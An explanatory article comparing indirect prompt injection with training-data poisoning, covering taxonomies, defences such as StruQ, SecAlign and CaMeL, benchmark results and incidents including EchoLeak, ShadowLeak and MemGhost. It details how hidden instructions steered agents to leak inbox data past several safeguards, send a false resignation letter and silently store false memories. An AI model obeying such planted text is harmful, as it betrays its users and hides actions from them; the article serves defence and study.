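# Indirect Prompt Injection through Training Data

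## What the attack is and where it enters

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on systems built around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. An attacker hides instructions in material that such a system will read while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. Training-time injection happens earlier, though it can start from the same web page. The attacker plants text in the data that a developer will use to train a model, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants or follows injections the attacker sends later.

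A hotel owner could add white text on a white background to a page of hotel reviews, instructing any AI assistant that reads the page to rank the hotel first and leave out complaints about it. When a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels in the town, the assistant fetches the page and receives the text without its colours, so it reads the hidden instructions along with the reviews. It then ranks the hotel first, and the traveller has no reason to suspect anything.

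Meanwhile, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has stored the page in an archive. The next year, a developer trains a new model on text from that archive, including the white paragraph. No traveller is asking for a comparison this time. The training program has the model predict each word on the page, measures how well it did, and adjusts it to predict a little better. The finished model may retain some trace of what the owner wanted, but a single page among billions probably has no measurable effect.

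### The terms

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model to work from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way applications append untrusted input to instructions from a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the chat. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who alters a document, page or message that the model will take in and may never use the application. This often harms the user.

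A model's context is everything it is given to produce an answer: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any pages or files the application has fetched. All of this reaches the model through one channel. NIST compares the weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. The potential harm is greater with agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as browsing, sending messages or running commands. The hotel owner's paragraph changed a recommendation, but a similar paragraph could cause an agent with access to a mailbox to send the mail elsewhere.

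Developers first pretrain a model to predict text gathered mostly from the web, and this stage uses by far the most text. The later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the typical pipeline NIST sketches, developers fine-tune the model on a small set of ideal answers, then train a second model to predict which answers people judge better. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes answers that score well more likely.

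Data poisoning is any deliberate corruption of training data to change a model's behaviour. Training-time injection is one form of it, but other forms involve no planted instructions. For example, IBM's *What is data poisoning?* describes an attacker who labels malware samples as safe so that a security model learns to ignore them. Researchers use the word "poisoning" on its own less consistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some use it only for tampering with data that the victim then trains on, while others include an attacker who runs the training and supplies a corrupted model, which the review calls "model poisoning". It helps to check which kind of attacker an experiment assumes, because someone who controls a whole training run can do much more than someone who can only publish web pages.

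Many poisoning experiments try to create a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a string or a situation. Early triggers for language models were odd strings inserted into a sentence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also include as triggers long templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages, and argue that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to say or do once the attack takes effect. Some payloads are fixed operations, such as putting a certain word in the answer. Others need only fit a description, and Fendley and colleagues give the example of an answer that contains an insult.

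A trigger can also be something that users type on their own. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker changes nothing at the time of use, and the model misbehaves on a chosen kind of ordinary input, such as anything that discusses political issues. This design would suit the hotel owner, because the hotel's own name would trigger the praise and the owner would not need access to any conversation. A secret string suits an attacker who expects to reach the finished model, either as a user or through a page the model will read.

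Two numbers recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied, and it depends heavily on whether the data is counted in documents or in tokens, the word fragments that models process. If one document in a thousand is poisoned and it is fifty times as long as each of the others, the poison rate is 0.1% of documents but close to 5% of tokens.

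### Where the standard classifications put them

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its output or extracting private information, and then by the capability the attacker needs. Injection and poisoning can serve the same goals, but they require different capabilities. Data poisoning requires training data control, the power to insert or modify training samples. Indirect prompt injection requires resource control, which NIST's glossary limits to resources that a model consumes "at inference time", meaning while it produces answers. The hotel owner's page could provide training data control if a crawler collects it for training, or resource control if an assistant retrieves it to answer a question.

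The other standard reference is a ranked list of ten risks for applications that use language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition. Data and model poisoning ranks fifth, down from fourth the year before, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Neither rank measures how often the attack happens. Practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of the score, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents determines the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but one could say the same of any feared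 risk with few recorded incidents. The same databases are a poor guide to poisoned pretraining data, because they collect software vulnerabilities and few people outside a developer can inspect a model's training data.

NIST and OWASP draw the line between indirect prompt injection and data poisoning in slightly different places. They differ on retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a store of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. NIST classes attacks on such a store as indirect prompt injection, even though it calls them "knowledge base poisoning". OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* counts the corruption of embedding data as poisoning, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning data. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and retrieval systems commonly use embeddings to find matches.) Li and colleagues offer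 a cleaner test for fine-tuning attacks, based on whether the model's parameters changed, and it also works for the wider distinction. Looking up a document doesn't change the parameters, so an instruction hidden in that document is an indirect prompt injection, no matter how long it has been in the store.

Other sources don't clearly distinguish indirect prompt injection from training data poisoning. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a web security tutorial, calls training data poisoning "a type of indirect prompt injection" and lists training data among the places where an attacker might leave a prompt. Mello (2025), in *Best of 2025*, gives the usual definition but then quotes Greg Anderson, chief executive of DefectDojo, as saying that indirect injections insert malicious content into the public data that a model "learns from". Swaney, in *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, summarises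 NIST's definition as poisoning the data that a model "draws from", which could describe either attack and omits the words about inference time. Even OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning includes a scenario in which an attacker inserts misleading data "via prompt injection".

People often confuse data poisoning with indirect prompt injection because both involve an attacker leaving text in a public place for an AI system to collect. But a company that confuses them may clean its training data when the problem is in the pages its assistant opens, or the reverse.

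### Reading an instruction and training on it

A model can follow an instruction in its context immediately, without any change to its weights. Post-training has already made it good at following such instructions, and the white paragraph is another one.

Pretraining has no such moment. For a document made of the tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce the quantity

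L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum is larger when these probabilities are lower. Each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum for the next batch of documents.

Training on the hotel page makes the model slightly more likely to write a paragraph like the white one after a run of hotel reviews. It doesn't train the model to rank the hotel first, because the page contains no such ranking. Training treats a command the same way as a recipe, as a string of tokens to predict. Phrasing the paragraph more forcefully doesn't help the attacker here, though it might if an assistant in use were reading the page.

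Fine-tuning on examples uses much the same arithmetic, but the model learns to predict an assistant's answer to a request, so anyone who slips examples into the set directly chooses behaviour the model is trained to copy. NIST notes that developers may collect fine-tuning examples and human feedback from large numbers of people, which gives an attacker a way in. The distinction between learning from text and obeying instructions in it is less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model produces answers with text in its context and may well obey an instruction it finds there. The behaviour that lasts after training depends on what the scoring rewarded.

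### Four routes by which planted text could take effect

For these reasons, a model cannot obey planted text during pretraining. The text can still do harm, because training adjusts the weights the model later uses to answer people. Planted text can affect the model's later behaviour by four routes.

The simplest method is imitation. The attacker writes documents that demonstrate the behaviour, such as many exchanges in which an assistant praises a particular hotel, and the model learns to continue similar exchanges in the same way. Most backdoor experiments follow this pattern, with the trigger in the first half of each example and the payload in the second.

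A model might also learn a stated rule and act on it. The documents would contain only the claim that assistants praise this hotel, with no examples, so the model would have to turn a description into behavior. Some pretraining experiments test this step.

Recall depends on attack prompts that people have already published. Users post texts that break a model's restrictions, and crawlers collect the posts. A later model trained on these posts may memorize one of the texts so well that a user can invoke it just by naming it, as some users report having done.

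The last route is to plant data that could make a model more likely to obey later injections, by training it to respond to instructions inside fetched material. The planted data need not contain the payload, because the attacker can deliver that later in a web page or an email. The most direct experiments on this route have used fine-tuning data.

The routes differ in what an attacker must do. For imitation, the attacker must write out the desired behaviour, probably many times, in text that resembles the conversations where it should appear. A stated rule is shorter to write but depends on the model making an inference. Recall may need no attacker at training time, since people who post attack prompts usually want to break a current model and may not be thinking about later ones. For preparation, the attacker must get material into both the training set and the context.

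### The two attacks compared

Anyone who can put text where a target's assistant will read it can attempt indirect prompt injection, for example by sending an email. Publishing a page for crawlers is no harder. To affect a model through its training data, the planted text must survive data curation (the extraction, filtering, deduplication and rewriting that turn crawled pages into a training set) and be frequent or distinctive enough to influence what the model learns.

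NIST says that poisoning attacks in general are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, but it describes a much easier method in its discussion of generative models. The second description seems more accurate for models that learn from web text. A dataset's publisher may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The publisher can counter this with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let anyone who downloads a page check that it has not changed. Hashes don't help if the page was already hostile when the publisher compiled the list.

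An ordinary injection can work the next time an assistant opens the page, and the attacker can often test it beforehand on the same product. A training-time injection has to wait for the crawl, the curation, both stages of training and the release, and meanwhile the attacker cannot easily find out whether any developer took the page. The wait is short only where a system keeps learning from its users. NIST's examples of real poisoning are all of that kind. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had corrupted it through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of one ransomware family until it misclassified the family. None of these systems resembles a language model that a developer pretrains once and then releases,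 so they are weak evidence about how easily an attacker could poison one.

An ordinary injection lasts as long as its text stays in the context, but memory features can extend it. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list widened its entry on prompt injection to cover instructions that end up in an assistant's saved memory, where they can affect every later session that reads from it. Behaviour trained into the weights needs no saved memory, but whether it survives further training has to be established case by case. NIST cites work in which backdoors survived both ordinary fine-tuning and additional safety training, though the attacker in that work controlled the initial model, which is more control than planting text on a web page gives. NIST also reports that in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model, most backdoors faded once the compromised participants stopped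 taking part regularly.

An injected page affects the people whose assistants open it, while a successful training-time injection reaches all of the model's users, including those who use it through other companies' products. NIST stresses that a small number of general-purpose models now support a wide range of applications. Training-time injection is harder to target, however. An attacker can email one person an injection that requests a specific file, but text in a training set can single out a victim only if the victim, or something the model reads on the victim's behalf, supplies the trigger.

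The hotel owner's page is easy to deal with if assistants only read it. Someone deletes the paragraph, and the next traveller gets an honest comparison. Any copy in a memory or document store needs deleting too, and messages an agent has already sent can't be undone. Once a developer has trained a model on the page, deleting it protects only future models. NIST, writing about the removal of personal records, describes two ways to take data out of a trained model. Exact unlearning means retraining without the data, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights to cancel the data's influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Either way, the developer first has to work out which documents were responsible. NIST describes a technique for this called poison forensics, which traces an attack to its source in the training set.

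To avoid part of the problem, OWASP's 2025 entry suggests keeping user-supplied text in a searchable database, where the developer can correct it without retraining the model. This makes clean-up much easier, but text retrieved from the database goes into the context, where the model can immediately follow an instruction in it.

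## Why injected instructions are hard to block in a running system

Organisations that have to defend against indirect prompt injection are pessimistic, though their published statements don't claim that it is the hardest attack on AI systems to mitigate. Microsoft (2025) calls it "challenging to mitigate". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a bleaker assessment in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, the database attack to which people often compare it.

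OpenAI compares injection with scams, and David C compares it with databases. Neither ranks it against data poisoning or any other attack on a model, so the superlative needs a separate argument.

### One stream of tokens

Injected instructions are hard to block first because a model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV and then appends the CV. If the applicant has hidden a line in it asking for approval, the model has to treat that line as part of the CV and not as an instruction. The markers that applications put between the parts of a prompt don't guarantee this, because a marker is just another token and the model has only learned from examples what usually follows it.

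Developers have also trained the model to follow instructions in text. Microsoft links the weakness to instruction tuning, the part of post-training that lets users set tasks in ordinary language, and the product can't work without that ability. Users also often want a model to follow instructions in outside material. Someone who asks a coding agent to install a program expects it to open the setup guide and carry out the steps. Whether a sentence in the guide is an attack depends on what the user would have wanted, so a label showing where the sentence came from isn't enough to identify an attack.

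An attacker doesn't need an account on the system or a software flaw to exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models in September, gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. The sender doesn't have to know which recipients use an agent to summarise their mail.

Defenders also cannot rely on guarding a short list of sources. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. The hostile material can also be an image. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test in which researchers changed a product's picture on a shopping page but not the words or ratings. The product's selection rate rose from 10% to 76.67%.

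Finally, the attacker can try again after seeing the defence. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a defence that stops 99% of them would fail at least once in 200 attempts with a probability of about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since every attack fails on some tasks, but the calculation shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts. David C expects attackers to need practice runs against a live system, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack during those runs.

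### Why SQL injection had a clean fix

SQL injection works because a vulnerable website pastes a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, the database determines the command's structure, and the visitor's text goes into the blank as a value. Even if that text is valid SQL, the database treats it as a string of characters.

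The fix works because a database processes commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and instructions and facts influence that prediction in the same kind of way. David C concludes that detectors, markers and special training all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security usage, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only make a language model less likely to be tricked and limit the damage, and a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

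SQL injection remained common for years even though parameterised queries are a clean fix. According to David C, the attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. The worry is that companies will repeat this with language models, building them into most applications before thinking about injection, when no equivalent of the parameterised query exists.

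Under the argument from tokens, nobody can guarantee that a model will never mistake data for an instruction, but the argument doesn't establish how often this happens. A model's learned boundary between the two might fail once in ten attempts or once in ten million, and only testing can measure the rate.

### Teaching the model a boundary

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from third parties. They used artificial conversations to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. When lower-ranking text conflicted with higher-ranking text, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. When the two were compatible, they trained it to follow both. The trained model resisted kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, but it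 also refused some harmless requests. Rijo calls the ranking "a preference, not a partition", which is a fair description because the model still reads everything through the same channel.

*StruQ* (Chen et al., 2024) comes closer to imitating the parameterised query. It puts the instruction and the outside data in separate sections marked with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes any copy of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the start of a new instruction section. The filter is ordinary code and works every time, but the model can still follow instructions it finds in the data section. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples in which the data contained a stray instruction and the correct answer ignored it. After this training, simple attacks almost never worked, but attacks optimised against the particular model could still succeed more than half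 the time.

SecAlign, from an overlapping group of researchers, changes what the model learns from each example. StruQ's training shows the model only a good answer. SecAlign supplies two, a good answer y₊ that deals with the user's request and a bad answer y₋ that obeys the injected instruction, and adjusts the model to reduce

L = − log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

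Here x is the prompt containing the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one, so the training directly discourages the bad answer. In the developers' own tests, optimised attacks on SecAlign models succeeded less than 15% of the time.

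Some defences don't change the model's weights. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft introduced "spotlighting", which alters outside text, for example by putting a special character between its words, so that the model can recognise every part of it as data. They reported that the attack success rate fell from more than 50% to below 2%.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A low success rate for attacks written before a defence existed is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The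 set included StruQ, spotlighting and a later version of SecAlign.

Detectors are programs that examine incoming text and block it if it looks like an injection. The crudest kind searches for known phrases, and David C warns against it because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A detector built from a trained model handles new wording better, but an attacker can search for wording it misses. Making the detector stricter blocks more legitimate material, including articles about prompt injection.

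Nasr and colleagues' result shows that the rates first published for these defences were a poor guide to how well they would withstand stronger attacks. It doesn't mean that nine in ten real injections get past the defences, because the tested attacks had advantages that a stranger sending an email lacks, such as many attempts and feedback on each.

Developers can search for attacks using information that outsiders lack. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections against its browser agent. Before committing to an attack, this model can try it in a simulator and read how the agent would reason and act. In one case it planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks the model had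 found and shipped the new version to all users of the browser. This process should catch some attacks before criminals find them, but it can't show how many remain.

### Rates for current models

Attacks from a fixed collection now rarely succeed against the best models. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with government institutes and model developers to build a benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions. The version used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The success rate at 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran it and tested the Claude models without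 their injection-specific safeguards.

The result depends on the version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The same model had a rate of 4.8% on the September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks in the report.

OpenAI's latest figures are of similar magnitude. Cross (2026) reports GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If both figures are shares of attacks resisted, then about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. OpenAI's test differs from Gray Swan's, so the results can't be used to compare the safety of the companies' models, but the gap fits the argument from tokens.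 A model can learn fairly reliably that a user ranks below a developer, but it has more trouble with a web page it has been asked to use.

Adaptive attackers succeed much more often than fixed collections of attacks. Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by practising on the test scenarios. Each cell in the table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, first without injection-specific safeguards and then with them. All the models could reason before answering.

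| Test reported by Anthropic | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.30% / 0.09% |
| Coding, newer Shade attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 90.93% / 18.21% | 19.47% / 15.76% |
| Computer use, Shade, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.25% / 1.46% |
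| Browser, attacks first made against Opus 4.7, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 2.09% / 0% | 0.28% / 0% |

The two coding rows use the same models and a similar set-up. Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%. Even with safeguards, the newer attacker found at least one successful attack on Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably regards this as a stress test, since a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact task and repeated attempts risk discovery. But the older attacker's low rates were partly due to its weakness, and the computer-use figures may have the same problem.

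Fable 5.1's coding results depend on a safeguard unrelated to prompt injection. A classifier flags requests that could help with hacking, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. With the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model. These included every successful attack, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. That result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier diverts requests that resemble hacking, and an injected instruction may create that resemblance. In that case, Fable 5.1 never received the worst of the attacks.

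The zeros in the browser row come from "auto mode", which combines a detector on incoming text with a classifier that can block the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. But these attacks were developed against an older model and reused without being tuned to auto mode. The Decoder based its optimistic headline on a similar result, zero successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The newer coding attacker succeeded against that same model nine times in ten.

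Even so, models became more resistant to injection over the year. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. In September, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 on the same kind of interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved.

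Outside testers continue to find gaps in models' defences. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which would mean that more realistic tasks exposed a weakness other published tests had missed. Rijo reports higher success rates for deployable shopping agents. In 3,168 trials of two such agents, the StakeBench researchers found that indirect injection worked between 41.67% and 68.16% of the time.

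Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks when assistants are widely used. If a hostile email worked on one assistant in a thousand and a million assistants read it, about a thousand would follow its instructions.

### Making a fooled model harmless

The strongest counterargument is that a system can be safe even if its model isn't. If the surrounding software blocks the model from sending money to new accounts, no wording in an email can make it do so. David C recommends putting most of the effort into ordinary code that limits what the system can do.

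Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea furthest in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a client's address in the notes from yesterday's meeting and send the client a report. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the second model extract the address, fetches the report and sends it. The second model reads the notes but has no tools, so an injection in them cannot add a step to the program.

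Injected text could still supply a false address, so CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A policy might forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from a document outsiders can edit, or require the user's approval first. The check is ordinary code, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text was.

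Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. That loss is modest for a security guarantee, but it includes some of the tasks people most want agents to do. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a shared to-do list, no model can write the program before reading the list. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if a policy requires approval too often, users learn to approve without checking.

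Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, is simpler to apply. David C relays a version for language models, from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose material it reads. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. Rijo recounts a related warning from Willison about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops data theft, but an email assistant needs all three to read and answer mail.

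OpenAI has its agents ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as making a purchase or sending an email, and advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account. It also discourages broad requests, such as telling the agent to handle the inbox as it sees fit. Each of these precautions removes some of the convenience that people use agents for. Confirmation also relies on the user noticing something wrong, which is difficult after the agent has taken fifty steps and its log is too long to read.

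None of these limits protects the content of an answer. The hotel owner's hidden paragraph is meant only to secure a better ranking, which an assistant can provide without permission to make purchases or send email. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't prevent this kind of attack, in which hostile text distorts a summary without changing any action. Such attacks can hurt competing sellers. In some StakeBench trials, the agent passed over a competing seller but still gave the shopper an acceptable recommendation, so a permission check would not have flagged the result and the shopper would have had no reason to object.

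### Harder than poisoning, or more exposed?

Much of the argument that injected instructions are the hardest to block is about how often attackers can try. Open access and easy retries make attacks frequent, but they don't make a given attack harder to stop. Two other points do concern mitigation. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and it has been trained to follow instructions. Poisoning has a problem similar to the first, since pretraining doesn't treat text from an honest author differently from other text.

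Poisoned training data and runtime injection differ more for the defender than for the attacker. Until training starts, the developer has the advantage over someone poisoning the data, because it can examine the data for months while the attacker gets little feedback. The advantage then shifts to the attacker. The developer may not know that its model contains a backdoor, and without the trigger it has no examples to train against. If the instructions are injected at runtime instead, a company can find the hostile text in its logs, remove the page, withdraw a permission and train the next version against the attack.

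Calling injection "hardest to mitigate" is therefore defensible if it means that nobody can promise a model will ignore every injected instruction, which results from Shade's newer attacker and *The Attacker Moves Second* both support. The claim is too strong if it means that nobody can prevent the harm, because CaMeL prevents a large class of harmful actions, with known drawbacks. There is also little evidence that injection is harder to mitigate than poisoning. Injection is clearly more exposed, but a successful poisoning is probably harder to discover and undo.

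Permission limits also offer some protection against a poisoned model. In a system like CaMeL, a trigger on a web page would reach only the model that has no tools, but one in the user's own request would reach the model that writes the program. Only the policies could then keep the backdoor from affecting the user's accounts. Training a model to ignore injected text, as StruQ and SecAlign do, gives less protection because poisoned fine-tuning data can undo that training.

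## Reported attacks on running systems

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that once an application retrieves outside text and calls other programs, an attacker can affect its users remotely. They demonstrated this on their own test applications and on working products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Most of the well-documented cases since then have also come from researchers, who usually tell the vendor before publishing.

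### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak what it had found. The attacker could send the email from any address and didn't need access to Copilot, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

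Copilot would read the email only if its search retrieved the text as relevant to an employee's question. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in each section. A question about any of these topics could bring the instructions into Copilot's context. They called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although the victim did have to ask Copilot something.

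The instructions had Copilot take the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the browser tried to load the image and so sent the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through.
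- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request.

The email also included a pretext for leaving it out of Copilot's cited sources, so the victim would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

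There is no sign that anyone except the researchers used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, fully mitigated and requiring no action from customers. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the fix on Microsoft's servers to May 2025 and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's potential severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

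EchoLeak was less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Willison, in a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. One of the earlier leaks was in Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. That attack required the victim to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove this step.

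ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, was harder for a victim's employer to detect. Researchers hid instructions in an email to a Gmail account connected to the feature, and the agent sent inbox data to an address they controlled. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the data left from the service's own servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was gone by early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

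Copilot could still leak data after EchoLeak was fixed. In June 2026, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which describes another command-injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain information. In August, researchers showed that Copilot could leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

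### False memories planted by email

EchoLeak had to succeed within a single answer, but an agent that keeps notes between sessions gives an attacker more time. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents such as OpenClaw, which runs continuously, handles its user's email and keeps a memory in text files. Their attack, MemGhost, is a single email that makes the agent save a false fact or preference without telling the user. The attacker controls only that email and doesn't see how the agent responds.

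The researchers trained a model to write these emails by practising on an imitation agent of their own. After each attempt, a second model judged the result, and the email received the score

R = R_inj × (R_stl + λ)

R_inj measures how well the agent saved the false memory, and R_stl measures how little its reply revealed. The small constant λ gives some credit to emails that plant the memory but get noticed. R_inj counted for a fifth as much if the agent saved the memory in storage that it only sometimes searches, rather than in a file that it loads every session. The training therefore favoured emails that would affect the agent in every session.

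The researchers ran a real mail server and mixed one hostile email in with harmless ones. The agent read the inbox either at the user's request or on a schedule while the user was away. In a later session, without the email in context, the user asked an ordinary question to which the false memory was relevant. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory without any sign of doing so and the memory then affected the later answer.

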